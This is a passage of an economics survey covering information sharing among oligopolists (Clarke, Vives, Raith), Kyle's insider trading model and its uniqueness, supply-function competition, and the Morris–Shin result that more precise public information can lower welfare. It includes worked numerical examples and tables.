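| Pooled forecasts, firms act as a monopoly | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.250 |

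Clarke proved that consumer surplus and total surplus rank the three arrangements in this order for any number of firms. He concluded that regulators face a dilemma, since pooling benefits society if the firms keep competing but also makes it easier for them to agree to restrict output. He also argued that firms that pool their forecasts without paying one another must be colluding, because they would otherwise lose from doing so. This inference depends on his assumptions that the firms sell identical goods and have constant unit costs.

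### Price competition and complementary goods

Vives (1984), in *Duopoly information equilibrium*, modeled two firms that sell differentiated products and compete in either quantities or prices. Before seeing its signal, each firm commits to how much of that signal to put into a common pool. Each firm then observes its own signal and the pool, and chooses its quantity or price.

Whether the firms choose quantities or prices, firm i's profit in suitable units is a_i(θ − a_i + 2ra_j). If they choose quantities and the goods are substitutes, such as two brands of coffee, r is negative because the rival's output lowers the price, and r reaches −0.5 when the goods are identical. If they choose prices (Bertrand competition), r is positive because a higher price at the rival sends customers to firm i. The signs are reversed for goods that people use together, such as printers and ink.

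Suppose firm 2 conceals its forecast. If firm 1 conceals too, the usual matching of coefficients gives

a_1 = ½E_1[θ]/(1 − rκ).

If firm 1 discloses, firm 2 can work out a_1 exactly and respond to it, and firm 1's rule becomes

a_1 = ½E_1[θ]/(1 − r).

Since κ is below 1, disclosure makes firm 1's action vary more and raises its profit if r is positive, and does the opposite if r is negative. A firm that sets a high price after good news benefits if its rival also learns the news and raises its own price, whereas a firm that raises output after good news is worse off if its rival does the same.

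The table gives firm 1's expected profit for each pair of choices, with κ = 0.5.

| r | Both conceal | Only firm 1 discloses | Only firm 2 discloses | Both disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.080 | 0.056 | 0.097 | 0.074 |
| −0.25 | 0.099 | 0.080 | 0.122 | 0.107 |
| 0.25 | 0.163 | 0.222 | 0.264 | 0.296 |

Whatever firm 2 does, firm 1 does better by concealing for both negative values of r and by disclosing for the positive value. Vives proved that these are dominant strategies in general. With substitute goods, firms conceal under quantity competition and disclose under price competition, and with complementary goods they do the opposite.

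At r = −0.25 the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would earn more if both disclosed, but each gains by withholding its own forecast. Firms that would not disclose voluntarily might therefore still sign a binding agreement to pool. For two firms, pooling is more profitable than privacy at every level of accuracy if −r is below 1/3, and at none if −r is above 0.414. Between these values, it is more profitable only when the forecasts are noisy enough. At these two limits, a unit of the rival's output lowers a firm's price by 0.67 and 0.83 times as much, respectively, as a unit of its own.

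Kirby showed that rising marginal costs have the same effect as product differences. If each firm's cost includes a term d·a_i², r becomes −1/(2(1 + d)), because a firm with steeply rising marginal costs is reluctant to change its output much, whatever its rival does. Two firms with κ = 0.5 gain from pooling their information once d exceeds 0.37. This threshold rises with the number of firms, and is 5.29 in one of Kirby's examples, which has between 13 and 14 firms and κ = 0.7.

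Vives found that better information about demand raises total surplus under quantity competition and lowers it under price competition, although firms value their own information in both. A price-setting firm that knows demand is strong can charge more, much as a monopolist would. When goods are substitutes, quantity-setting firms always share less information than is socially optimal. Price-setting firms' decision to share may be socially optimal, but only if the goods are close substitutes.

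### Correlated forecast errors

Clarke assumed independent errors, though he remarked that correlation would leave his qualitative results unchanged. Gal-Or's *Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (1985) allowed correlated errors and let each quantity-setting firm choose how completely to reveal its signal. In the symmetric equilibria she considered, no firm reveals anything, whatever the degree of correlation.

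Correlation between the signal errors does not change the disclosure decision. If the errors have correlation ρ and firm 1 conceals its signal, its action is ½E_1[θ]/(1 − rλ), with λ in place of κ. If it discloses, its action is ½E_1[θ]/(1 − r), as before. Since λ is below 1 unless the errors are identical, concealing remains better for any negative r, but correlation makes the loss from disclosure smaller. With identical goods and v = 1, a concealing firm earns 0.080 at ρ = 0 and 0.066 at ρ = 0.5, while a firm that alone discloses earns 0.056 in both cases.

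Correlation matters more if firms can choose which firms to share their signals with. Currarini and Feri, in *Information sharing in oligopoly*, describe their later work on firms that exchange signals in pairs. When the errors in the signals are correlated, two firms that swap signals each learn something about every other firm's signal. The outsiders learn nothing, so the exchange does not make their outputs move more closely with those of the pair. Such exchanges can occur in equilibrium even if the firms sell identical goods, and the gain to the pair grows with the number of outsiders.

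### Common and firm-specific uncertainty

By the late 1980s the literature contained many models with opposite conclusions. Firms seemed to conceal information about demand and reveal information about costs, but the results also depended on the type of competition. Raith (1996) set up a general model that covered nearly all of them. Each firm i has its own state, θ_i, and a signal of it. The states may be correlated, and so may the errors. Currarini and Feri organise Raith's results around three cases:

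- *Common value.* All the θ_i are the same variable, such as the strength of market demand, and every firm sees it with noise.
- *Independent values.* The states are independent of one another, and so are the errors.
- *Perfect signals.* Each firm knows its own θ_i exactly, and the states may be correlated.

Raith separated two effects of disclosing a signal. Rivals may learn about their own profit functions, which raises the disclosing firm's profit if actions are strategic complements and lowers it if they are substitutes. Rivals also learn about the disclosing firm's profit function, which always raises that firm's profit.

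The second effect is easiest to see if firm 1 knows θ_1 exactly and θ_2 is independent of it. If firm 1 conceals θ_1, it expects firm 2 to choose its average action, and so chooses ½θ_1. If it discloses θ_1, firm 2 responds with r times firm 1's action, and firm 1 responds with r times that response, so that

a_1 = ½θ_1/(1 − r²).

Since r² is positive, disclosure makes firm 1's action vary more whatever the sign of r. At r = −0.5, disclosure raises its expected profit from 0.250 to 0.444. Under quantity competition, for example, a firm that reveals strong demand for its own product makes its rival cut output just when the firm itself wants to expand.

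With independent values or perfect signals, rivals have nothing to learn about their own profits, so only the favourable effect remains and disclosure is a dominant strategy. With a common value, both effects favour disclosure if strategies are complements. If strategies are substitutes, the effects conflict and the harmful one is larger, so firms conceal, as Clarke, Gal-Or and Vives had found. Raith's account distinguishes cases by whether a firm's signal would help its rivals estimate their own profits, rather than by whether the uncertainty is about demand or cost.

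When firms can make binding agreements, complete pooling is always profitable with independent values or perfect signals. With a common value, Currarini and Feri's condition for it to be profitable is, in the present notation, −r < 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of firms and r is the response to each rival. The threshold is 1/3 for two firms and falls as firms are added, because each then shares its forecast with more rivals.

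Vives notes an exception to the general rule in *The Pros and Cons* (2006): firms that compete in prices conceal private information about their costs. If firm i has unit cost c_i, its profit contains the product of c_i and the rival's price, with a minus sign. This term lowers the firm's profit but does not affect its choice of price. If the firm reveals high costs, its rival raises prices, which sends the firm extra customers when it earns little on each. If it reveals low costs, the rival cuts prices, and the firm loses customers when it earns more on each.

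### Trade associations and antitrust

Kirby applied the theory to trade associations, many of which collect sales figures from members and return the totals. Of the 64 associations she surveyed, 24 ran such an exchange, and eight of those gave the results only to contributing members. The US Justice Department had brought antitrust suits against several associations in the 1920s, and economists had argued ever since about whether these exchanges help or harm competition.

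When only contributors see the results, a firm that withholds its figure loses access to everyone else's. Kirby proved that if all firms prefer pooling to privacy, then pooling is an equilibrium under this rule, because no member gains by leaving. This removes the prisoner's dilemma at r = −0.25. She also found that pooling always raises expected consumer surplus in her model.

Clarke's inference from pooling to collusion therefore holds only for markets like the one he models. Vives argues in his 2006 survey that information sharing is not in itself evidence of a cartel, since many competing firms profit from it. He recommends that regulators look at the kind of data firms exchange. Individual prices and quantities let cartel members catch anyone who cheats, and industry totals are much less useful for this. In 1992 the European Commission prohibited a detailed exchange among British tractor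 makers that let each firm follow its rivals' sales. It found that a firm's own data and industry totals were enough to operate in that market.

Almost all these models assume that firms commit to a sharing rule before they see their signals and that whatever they share is true. If firms decide afterwards, silence is itself informative. Suppose quantity-setting firms can prove their costs to one another. The firm with the lowest costs will do so, because its rivals then produce less. Rivals will suspect any silent firm of having higher costs, so the firm with the next lowest costs will also reveal them, and so on until every firm has. This unravelling fails if firms cannot prove their costs, because all would like to seem efficient and nobody believes their announcements. It can also fail if rivals are unsure whether a firm has any information to reveal.

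Comparing full pooling with full privacy also leaves out intermediate arrangements. Later work on signal design found that firms may do best with partly noisy private signals.

### Distributions other than the normal

Li (1985), in *Cournot Oligopoly with Information Sharing*, showed that the results do not need normal variables. He assumed that each signal equals θ on average, that the signals are independent once θ is known, and that the expected value of θ given the signals is a linear function of them. The last assumption matters most because it lets matching coefficients work exactly as before.

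Li, McKelvey and Page (1985), in *Optimal Research for Cournot Oligopolists*, worked out three pairs of distributions that satisfy the assumptions. One is the normal pair. In the gamma–Poisson pair, θ is positive and might be the average number of customers who arrive each week. Suppose θ has a gamma distribution with shape 4 and rate 2, which has mean 2, and a firm counts customers for three weeks. Its signal s_i is the average weekly count, and its estimate is

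E[θ|s_i] = (4 + 3s_i)/(2 + 3) = 0.4 × 2 + 0.6s_i.

A firm that counts five customers a week expects 3.8. As with normal variables, this is a weighted average of the prior mean and the signal, here with κ = 0.6. In the beta–binomial pair, θ is a probability and the signal is the share of trials that succeed. This pair suits cases such as a chemical industry that is uncertain how likely its products are to be toxic.

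Unlike in the normal case, the noise in a Poisson count grows with θ, so Li defined a signal's precision as one divided by the average variance of its noise. The uncertainty left after a firm sees its signal also depends on the signal's value. Neither difference affects the equilibrium, because outputs depend only on means. With gamma–Poisson uncertainty, demand cannot be negative, and neither can outputs in the two-firm equilibrium. The price can still be negative, since each firm produces something even if it counts no customers.

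Li and his co-authors also proved that the linear equilibrium is unique, for any number of firms. Suppose another equilibrium exists, and let V_i be the difference between the outputs that firm i's two rules prescribe. Subtracting one set of best-response equations from the other gives 2V_i = −ΣE_i[V_j], where the sum runs over all rivals j. Moving one V_i to the right-hand side gives

V_i = −Σ_jE_i[V_j],

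with firm i now included in the sum. Multiply by V_i, take expected values and add up over all firms. The left-hand side becomes the sum of the expected values of V_i², which cannot be negative. The right-hand side becomes minus the expected value of (ΣV_i)², which cannot be positive. Both must be zero, so the two equilibria are the same. The proof does not use the shape of the distribution.

### Many firms and accurate forecasts

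Li then studied disclosure by n firms with equally precise signals. Each signal resembles a sample of observations, so a firm can release all of it, some of it or none. If firms can only release everything or nothing, no firm releases anything in the unique equilibrium. If partial release is possible, no disclosure is the unique symmetric equilibrium, and Li conjectured that there are no asymmetric ones. In the published version, he added that if the uncertainty is specific to each firm, the unique equilibrium is full disclosure, which agrees with Raith's later classification.

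As the number of firms grows, total output approaches its level under pooling, even though the firms never pool their forecasts. With κ = 0.5 and two firms, total output rises by 0.40 for each unit of the average forecast, compared with 0.44 under pooling. With ten firms the figures are 0.77 and 0.83, and with a hundred they are 0.971 and 0.980. The average of many independent forecasts is close to θ, so total output approaches θ and the price approaches unit cost. Li proved that the difference in total output disappears as total information grows, whether through more firms or more precise signals. The result for precise signals also explains the indifference that Novshek and Sonnenschein found. At a noise variance of 0.01, two firms each lose only 0.0002 by pooling, compared with 0.006 at a noise variance of 1.

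As the number of firms grows, a firm's profits with private and with pooled information converge only in absolute terms. At κ = 0.5, the part of profit that comes from responding to demand shrinks towards zero in both cases, but with private information it approaches twice its level under pooling.

The convergence also depends on constant unit costs. *Aggregation of Information in Simple Market Mechanisms* considers a market with infinitely many small firms, where the price is θ minus average output and a firm producing a_i has a cost of ½a_i². If everyone knew θ, average output would rise by 0.5 for each unit of θ. With private forecasts and κ = 0.5, it rises by only 0.33, however many firms there are. Firms with high forecasts also produce more than firms with low ones, although their costs are identical, and this raises the industry's total cost of producing the same output. With constant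 unit costs, such differences in output would not raise total cost.

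## Markets where prices reveal signals, 1985–2026

Traders in a financial market can learn about their rivals' signals from the price, but firms that commit to an output before any price forms cannot. Heavy buying suggests that somebody has good news, so dealers raise the price. A trader with good news must therefore allow for the effect of its own order on the price.

When a price serves as a signal, it depends on the traders' actions, as the signal does in Witsenhausen's counterexample. A price that responds to many orders is normally distributed only if every order is a linear function of normal variables. If one trader used a rule with jumps, the price would not be normal, and the formula for conditional means would fail for everyone who reads the price. Economists therefore assume that everyone trades linearly, work out what the price then reveals, and check that nobody gains by trading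 differently.

### Kyle's insider

Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, considered an asset whose value θ is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ_θ. Noise traders, who trade for reasons unrelated to θ, buy a quantity u that is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ_u and independent of θ. An insider who knows θ buys a quantity a, chosen without seeing u. Negative quantities are sales. Market makers, the dealers who take the other side of every trade, see only the total order y = a + u. Competition among them drives the price to their best estimate of the value, p = E[θ|y], so on average they break even.

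Suppose the market makers use the linear rule p = μ + hy. The price impact h is the rise in price per unit bought. (Economists call it "Kyle's lambda", but it is unrelated to the λ that links two players' signals.) The insider expects u to be zero, and so expects a profit of

a(θ − μ − ha).

Expected profit is largest at a = (θ − μ)/(2h), so the insider's rule is linear with coefficient b = 1/(2h). The insider trades enough that it expects the price to move halfway from μ to θ.

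With this rule, θ and y are jointly normal, with Cov(θ, y) = bσ_θ² and Var(y) = b²σ_θ² + σ_u². The market makers' estimate is therefore linear too, with slope

h = bσ_θ²/(b²σ_θ² + σ_u²).

Substituting h = 1/(2b) gives b²σ_θ² = σ_u², and hence

b = σ_u/σ_θ and h = σ_θ/(2σ_u).

If the asset's value θ has variance 4 and noise traders' demand has standard deviation 10, the insider buys 5(θ − μ) units, and each unit bought raises the price by 0.1. If θ is 3 above μ, the insider buys 15 units at an expected price of 1.5 above μ, for an expected profit of 22.5. Averaged over all values of θ, the insider's profit is 10, which equals the noise traders' average loss.

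Seeing the price reduces the variance of θ from 4 to 2, and it halves the variance whatever the two standard deviations are. If noise trading doubles, the insider can hide larger orders in it, so b doubles to 10 and h falls to 0.05. The insider's profit doubles, but the price reveals as much as before.

### Could the insider trade nonlinearly?

As with the two firms, finding a linear equilibrium does not show that it is the only one. A nonlinear trading rule and a nonlinear pricing rule might also form an equilibrium, and the theorems on static signals cannot rule this out.

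Boulatov, Kyle and Livdan (2012), in *Uniqueness of Equilibrium in the Single-Period Kyle'85 Model*, argued that Kyle's linear equilibrium is the only one among trading rules that have finite variance and are smooth except at isolated break points. McLennan, Monteiro and Tourky (2014), in *On uniqueness of equilibrium in the Kyle Model*, still described the general question as unresolved. Monteiro and Tourky (2026), in *The One-Period Kyle Model Has One Equilibrium*, settled it by showing that Kyle's equilibrium is the only one even if the insider may use any measurable function, a class that includes practically every rule one could write down.

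The proof bounds the noise traders' expected loss, Γ = E[u(p − θ)]. Let θ and u have mean 0 and variance 1. Because p is the best estimate of θ given y, 2p − θ also has variance 1. Its covariance with u is 2Γ, since u and θ are independent. The covariance of two variables with variance 1 cannot exceed 1, so Γ is at most ½ whatever rule the insider uses. It reaches ½ only if 2p − θ always equals u, which requires the insider's order to be θ plus a constant.

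The other half of the proof shows that Γ is at least ½ in any equilibrium. Market makers break even, so Γ is also the insider's average profit. Let G(θ) be the insider's expected profit from its best order a, and let g(θ) be the price impact at that order. Optimality implies G = a²g and G′ = a. Let H have the same sign as a and satisfy H² = 2G. Then H′ = 1/√(2g). The averages of G and g over θ both equal Γ, so H² and 1/H′² both have average 2Γ.

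A function of a standard normal variable has variance at least the square of its average slope, so the average of H′ is at most √(2Γ). The average of 1/H′ is also at most √(2Γ). The average of a positive quantity times the average of its reciprocal is at least 1, so 2Γ is at least 1. Together with the other half of the argument, Γ ≤ ½, this gives Γ = ½. The insider's order is then θ plus a constant, and profit maximisation makes the constant zero.

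Normality matters for this result. Monteiro and Tourky cite a model by Cho and El Karoui in which the asset has only two possible values and the single equilibrium has a strongly nonlinear price. The result also matters for empirical work, because researchers widely use estimates of h to measure how illiquid a market is. If Kyle's model had several equilibria, the same market could have several values of h.

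### Many traders with arbitrary correlations

Kyle's model has a single insider, who knows the asset's value. Lambert, Ostrovsky and Panov (2017), in *Strategic Trading in Informationally Complex Environments*, allow any number of traders, each with any number of signals. The signals may concern the asset's value θ, the noise traders' demand u or the errors in other traders' signals, and the market makers may have signals of their own. All the variables are jointly normal, and their covariances can take any form as long as at least one trader knows something about θ that the market makers don't, and the market makers don't know u exactly. Under these conditions exactly one linear equilibrium exists. The theorem does not cover nonlinear equilibria.

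Suppose the market makers see only the total order, and measure all variables from their means. Trader i's best order is then

a_i = E_i[θ]/(2h) − ½Σ_jE_i[a_j] − ½E_i[u],

where the sum runs over the other traders. If h were fixed, this would be the quantity competition of the previous section, with h as the slope of demand. Matching coefficients gives ordinary linear equations, and their solution has the form b_i = A_i/h − B_i, where A_i and B_i depend only on the covariances. The market makers' condition p = E[θ|y] then turns into a quadratic equation in 1/h, the depth of the market. Lambert and colleagues prove that it always has exactly one positive root.

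For n traders with one equally precise signal each and independent noise demand, their solution reduces to

b = σ_u/√(n Var(s_i)) and h = κ/(b(2 + (n − 1)λ)).

The coefficient b does not depend on λ. When rivals' signals become more alike, each trader would trade less at a given price impact, as the quantity-setting firms did, but the price impact also falls and the two changes cancel. The correlation does affect how much the price reveals about θ. With the earlier variances of 4 for the asset and 100 for noise demand, and two traders whose errors have variance 4, each trader buys 2.5 units per unit of its signal. If the errors are independent, h is 0.080 and observing the price removes 40% of the variance of θ. If they are identical, h is 0.067 and observing the price removes 33%.

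More information can hurt the trader who receives it. In an example by Lambert and colleagues, trader 1 sees θ plus an error and trader 2 sees θ, with all variances equal to 1. Trader 1's expected profit is 0.086 and trader 2's is 0.388. If trader 2 also learns trader 1's error, trader 2 trades against half of trader 1's resulting mistake. That protects trader 1, who then trades more aggressively, and the market makers respond by raising h from 0.474 to 0.486. Trader 1's profit rises to 0.114 and trader 2's falls to 0.372. Within a single market, though, a trader who knows everything another trader knows, and more, never earns less than that trader.

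Competition brings information into the price. If n insiders all know θ, the price removes a share n/(n + 1) of θ's variance. In the numerical market above, the remaining variance is 2 with one insider, 1.33 with two and 0.36 with ten, and the insiders' combined profit is 10, 9.43 and 5.75 respectively. Lambert and colleagues extend this to several groups that receive different signals. As every group grows, the price approaches the best estimate of θ from all the groups' and market makers' signals combined. If a group's information were not almost fully in the price, each of its many members could still profit from it.

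Whether the price reflects the evidence about θ in noise traders' demand, u, depends on the sign of the correlation between u and θ given all the signals. If it is positive, the price also comes to reflect this evidence, with exactly the right weight. If it is negative, an ideal observer would lower the estimate of θ when u is high. The market makers cannot do so, because the price impact is positive and u is part of the total order. Instead, informed orders become ever more variable as the groups grow, h shrinks towards zero, and u drops out of the price.

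The result requires that the traders and market makers cannot work out u even by pooling their information. Suppose u always equals −θ and the insiders know θ. In equilibrium their orders add up to θ, so the total order is always zero and the price reveals nothing, however many insiders there are.

Markets may also contain some information that many traders hold and some that only a few hold. In the limit, as the number of traders with the widely held information grows, that information affects the price as if the market makers had observed it and the few other traders had not. Those few would therefore profit from learning it. Its holders earn almost nothing from it, so they would lose little by selling it.

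### Choosing a schedule instead of a quantity

Kyle's traders choose a quantity before they know the price. In electricity markets and treasury auctions, bidders submit schedules stating how much they will sell or buy at each price. These schedules let bidders account in advance for the information each price would reveal.

Vives (2011), in *Strategic Supply Function Competition With Private Information*, studied sellers with correlated costs. Seller i's cost is θ_i for each unit plus a quadratic term, and its signal is θ_i plus independent noise. If the other sellers use linear schedules, each extra unit that seller i offers lowers the price by an amount d. Vives (2009), in the working-paper version of *Strategic Supply Function Competition with Private Information*, shows that the best schedule is

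a_i = (p − E[θ_i|s_i, p])/(d + c),

where c is the rise in marginal cost per unit produced. The expectation is conditional on the price, because a high price suggests that rivals have seen signs of high costs. If costs are correlated, seller i's own cost is then probably high too, so it offers less extra output when the price rises than it otherwise would.

This caution gives every seller more market power, because a seller that withholds output raises the price by more when rivals barely expand in response. Suppose two sellers face a price that falls by 1 per unit sold, c is 1, and the costs and the errors all have variance 1. Vives's equations then give the following values.

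| Correlation between the two costs | Change in a seller's supply per unit rise in price | Margin over marginal cost, per unit sold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 0.8 | −0.26 | 1.35 |
| Approaching 1 | −0.50 | 2.00 |

The margin would be 1 if the sellers chose quantities and 2 if they formed a cartel. When costs are strongly correlated, the supply schedules slope downwards, and in the limit the sellers earn a cartel's margin without any agreement. Noisier signals have a similar effect. The equilibrium is the only symmetric linear one.

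A seller's own signal and the price together contain everything the sellers jointly know about that seller's cost. The seller still uses its own signal because the price reveals only the average signal, and its cost differs from the average cost. If costs are perfectly correlated, they are identical, so every seller would rely on the price alone. No signal would then enter the price, and the linear equilibrium breaks down. Kyle had avoided this problem in a similar 1989 model by adding noise traders.

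If everyone knows all the costs or values exactly, only one price can occur, so a bidder doesn't care what its schedule specifies at other prices. But those parts of the schedule determine its rivals' market power, so there are many equilibria. Klemperer and Meyer showed in 1989 that a little uncertainty can single out one of them. In *Information, market power, and price volatility*, Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2021) found that the one singled out depends on what the uncertainty is about.

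They consider N buyers who value the good differently. Each buyer knows nearly everything about all the values, but a small component φ_i of its own value is uncertain. Its signal about this component is

s_i = φ_i − (1 − γ)φ̄,

where φ̄ is the average of the components and γ is a fixed number that sets how the signal mixes the two. In equilibrium the price reveals φ̄, so each buyer can work out φ_i exactly. If γ is below 1, a high price is good news about the buyer's own value, so its demand falls less as the price rises. That gives the other buyers more power to lower the price by holding back. If γ is above 1, a high price is bad news, and demand responds more strongly.

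With two buyers and a price that rises by 1 per unit supplied, each buyer's price impact is 0.62 at γ = 1. As γ falls to 0, it approaches 2, the level at which the buyers act like a single buyer. It grows without limit as γ falls towards −1, so trade shrinks to zero, and it approaches zero as γ becomes large, which is perfect competition. These results hold however small the variance of the φ_i is, so one can infer almost nothing about bidders' market power from knowing that they are almost perfectly informed.

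Price volatility is easier to bound. Bergemann and colleagues show that the variance of the price is always below the variance of the average value, whatever signals the buyers receive. This is because the price is proportional to the buyers' average estimate of their values, and an estimate never varies more than the thing it estimates. The findings are reversed when firms choose quantities. The number of firms then fixes the degree of market power, and signals can make the price vary over a much wider range.

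When a price carries noise, there can also be more than one linear equilibrium, or none. Bernhardt and Taub (2014), in *Learning about Common and Private Values in Oligopoly*, analyse two firms that each see a noisy signal of the price and know how their own outputs move it. If strong demand for its own product leads firm 1 to expand, firm 2 detects part of the expansion in the price and cuts its output, which encourages firm 1 to respond more strongly to its private news. The price then reveals more, and firm 2 offsets more. If the firm-specific shocks are small compared with the noise in the price, there is one linear equilibrium. With larger shocks there are two, one in which both firms respond weakly and one in which they respond strongly. With still larger shocks there are none.

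### Forecasting the forecasts of others

Kyle also let the insider trade in a sequence of auctions. A large buy order raises the price at later auctions, so the insider spreads its orders out. As the auctions become more frequent, price impact and price volatility both approach constant levels, and the price reaches θ by the end of trading. For the continuous-time model, *A New Approach for the Continuous Time Kyle-Back Strategic Insider Equilibrium Problem* (2025) gives what it describes as the first uniqueness result that does not restrict equilibria to a special form.

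The sequence of auctions remains easy to analyse because only one trader, the insider, has private information. The insider can read the market makers' current estimate from the latest price and doesn't have to guess anyone else's private estimate.

When two traders hold different signals, each trader revises its estimate of θ after every price, along with its estimate of the other's estimate, and so on. In a game played once, each of these estimates is a multiple of the trader's signal s_i, so the regress reduces to a geometric series. After several rounds, the estimates are different weighted sums of everything the trader has observed, and each may help predict the next price. Robert Townsend identified this problem of forecasting the forecasts of others, and Thomas Sargent later showed that a finite list of variables may not be enough to track these estimates, even if everything is linear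 and normal.

Babichenko (2026), in *Forecasting and Manipulating the Forecasts of Others*, describes how earlier models avoided the difficulty of tracking players' beliefs about each other's beliefs. Some make each player too small to affect what others learn, or fix the signals in advance. Others rely on public histories, or cut off the hierarchy of beliefs after a few levels. Babichenko keeps the full problem but tracks each player's beliefs about the random shocks that have driven everything so far. In a card game, this would mean tracking beliefs about the order of the shuffled deck, from which beliefs about other players' hands, and about their beliefs, would follow.

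In the two-player version, both players' actions and random shocks move a state θ_t, which each player observes only with private noise. If player 2 follows a linear rule, its estimate of the state is a fixed weighted sum of past shocks. Player 1 can then estimate player 2's estimate by applying the same weights to its own estimates of those shocks. Repeating this step gives every higher-order estimate, so none of them needs a separate variable.

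The unknowns are weights that measure how strongly an action at one time responds to a shock at an earlier time. There are infinitely many, one for each pair of times, but they are not random, and a computer can approximate them on a grid. With 40 points in time, Babichenko's calculation converges in 19 rounds. Any set of weights that solves the equations is a Nash equilibrium, even if a player can deviate to a nonlinear rule with finite variance.

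The equations contain a term that Babichenko calls the information wedge, the value to a player of shifting the other's beliefs. It is zero if a player's actions cannot affect what the other observes. In the main example, player 1 wants the state near 1 and player 2 wants it near −1. If they pool their signals, both players' costs fall, by about ten times as much as when they share a target. Most of the benefit therefore comes from ending the effort to mislead each other rather than from better estimates.

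The accuracy of the signals also changes the players' average actions, whereas in the static LQG game the average action is the same under every information structure. Babichenko then divides a fixed amount of signal precision between two players, one of whom can move the state at a quarter of the other's cost. Total cost is lowest when that player receives all the precision. The uninformed player then pushes back less, so the two waste less effort against each other, and even the uninformed player has lower costs than under an equal split.

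## Public and private signals in coordination games, 2002–2015

People usually combine what they know privately with information that many people share, such as market prices, official statistics, central bank forecasts and newspaper reports. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, found that more accurate public information may not always leave people better off if each person wants to act like everyone else.

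### A large coordination game

Morris and Shin started from John Maynard Keynes's comparison of financial markets to a newspaper competition. Readers pick the prettiest faces from a page of photographs, and those who pick the most popular faces can win a prize. To win, a reader must guess what other readers will pick, and they are guessing too. Economists call such games beauty contests.

The model has so many players that no single action affects the average action, ā. Player i's loss is

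(1 − r)(a_i − θ)² + r(L_i − L̄),

where L_i is the average squared distance between player i's action and everyone else's, L̄ is the average of L_i over all players, and r lies between 0 and 1. The second part is a race in which one player's gain is another's loss: players do well if they are closer to the crowd than most people are. Added up over everyone, it is zero. The average loss therefore depends only on how far actions are from θ, and society gains nothing when players move closer to one another.

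Each player still wants to be near the others, so the best response has the familiar form

a_i = (1 − r)E_i[θ] + rE_i[ā].

An older model by Edmund Phelps and Robert Lucas leads to the same equation. Sellers on each of many islands offer more when the local price exceeds their estimate of the average price elsewhere, and buyers demand more when they think the money supply, θ, is large. The market-clearing price on island i is a_i, and r rises as sellers' response to prices grows relative to buyers'.

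Each player sees a public signal y = θ + η and a private signal x_i = θ + ε_i. The errors are normal and independent, the public signal has precision α and every private signal has precision β. Players know nothing else about θ, so their estimate weights the two signals by precision:

E_i[θ] = κx_i + (1 − κ)y, with κ = β/(α + β).

Now suppose everyone uses the rule a_j = bx_j + (1 − b)y. In a large population the private errors cancel out, so ā = bθ + (1 − b)y. Player i's best response is therefore

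a_i = (1 − r + rb)E_i[θ] + r(1 − b)y,

in which x_i has the coefficient (1 − r + rb)κ. Setting this equal to b gives b = (1 − r)κ/(1 − rκ), which is the two-firm formula with λ = κ. In terms of the precisions,

a_i = [αy + β(1 − r)x_i]/[α + β(1 − r)].

Players weight their private signals as if these had only 1 − r times their true precision. If the two signals are equally precise about θ and r = 0.75, the public signal gets a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.5, because players know that everyone else has seen it too.

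The effect is weaker in small groups. In *Price of Privacy in the Keynesian Beauty Contest*, Elzayn and Schutzman (2019) solved a version with n players in which each player's own action counts towards the average. With the same numbers, the public signal gets a weight of 0.64 if there are two players and 0.77 if there are ten.

When r is negative, players give the private signal more weight than its precision justifies. Morris and Shin found an early example in Radner's 1962 paper on teams, where a team's loss rises with the product of its two members' errors.

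### Expectations about expectations

The same equilibrium follows from Harsanyi's regress. Suppose the public signal is 0, player i's private signal is 8, and the two are equally precise. Player i estimates θ to be 4. Player i expects the other private signals to average 4, so it expects the others' estimates of θ to average 2, their estimates of the average estimate to average 1, and so on. Each step multiplies the weight on x_i by κ, which is one half here, so the expectations approach the public signal.

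Write Ē[θ] for the average estimate of θ. Substituting the best-response equation into itself again and again gives

a_i = (1 − r)(E_i[θ] + rE_i[Ē[θ]] + r²E_i[Ē[Ē[θ]]] + …).

The weight on x_i in this sum is (1 − r)(κ + rκ² + r²κ³ + …), which equals b. With r = 0.75, the player in the example expects θ to be 4 and chooses 0.25 × (4 + 1.5 + 0.5625 + …) = 1.6.

By the law of iterated expectations, a person's best guess of their own later estimate is their current estimate. The law does not hold for average estimates, since player i's estimate is 4 but it expects the average estimate to be 2. If the law did hold, every term in the sum would be the same, and each player would choose exactly its estimate of θ, which is the socially optimal choice.

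Morris and Shin also used this repeated substitution to argue that no other equilibrium exists. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, noticed a gap in the argument. After k substitutions, a term remains with r^k times an expectation about the average action. The factor r^k shrinks towards zero, but the expectation might grow because actions have no upper limit. They point out that bounding actions closes the gap. Radner's theorem also closes it when θ has a normal prior. Ui and Yoshizawa (2013), in *Characterizing Social Value of Information*, used the theorem to prove that the equilibrium is unique for any number of players whenever r is below 1.

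### When a better public signal does harm

The error in a player's action is

a_i − θ = [αη + β(1 − r)ε_i]/[α + β(1 − r)].

Since η has variance 1/α and ε_i has variance 1/β, the expected squared error is

E[(a_i − θ)²] = [α + β(1 − r)²]/[α + β(1 − r)]².

The table gives this welfare loss for r = 0.75 and β = 1 and, for comparison, the loss if every player chose their estimate of θ.

| Public precision α | Weight on y in the estimate | Weight on y in the action | Equilibrium loss | Loss if players chose their estimates |
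|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| 1/2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

At α = 1/8 the public signal's error has a variance of 8. Players should give this signal a weight of one ninth, but they give it one third. The public error then contributes 8/9 to the loss and the private error 4/9, for a total of 1.33. Players would be better off on average if nobody had published the signal. They would also be better off if they all ignored it, but each would then gain by using it.

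Differentiating the loss shows that it rises with α exactly when

α/β < (2r − 1)(1 − r).

More precise public signals can increase the loss only if r is above one half, whereas more precise private signals always reduce it. If an agency could choose any public precision up to some maximum at no cost, it would do best either to choose the maximum or to publish nothing. The better informed people already are, the higher the maximum must be to justify publishing.

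Morris and Shin related this to decisions statistical agencies face. Australia had moved from monthly to quarterly trade figures because officials thought errors in the monthly ones made markets too volatile, and people in Japan were debating whether to publish preliminary estimates of national output.

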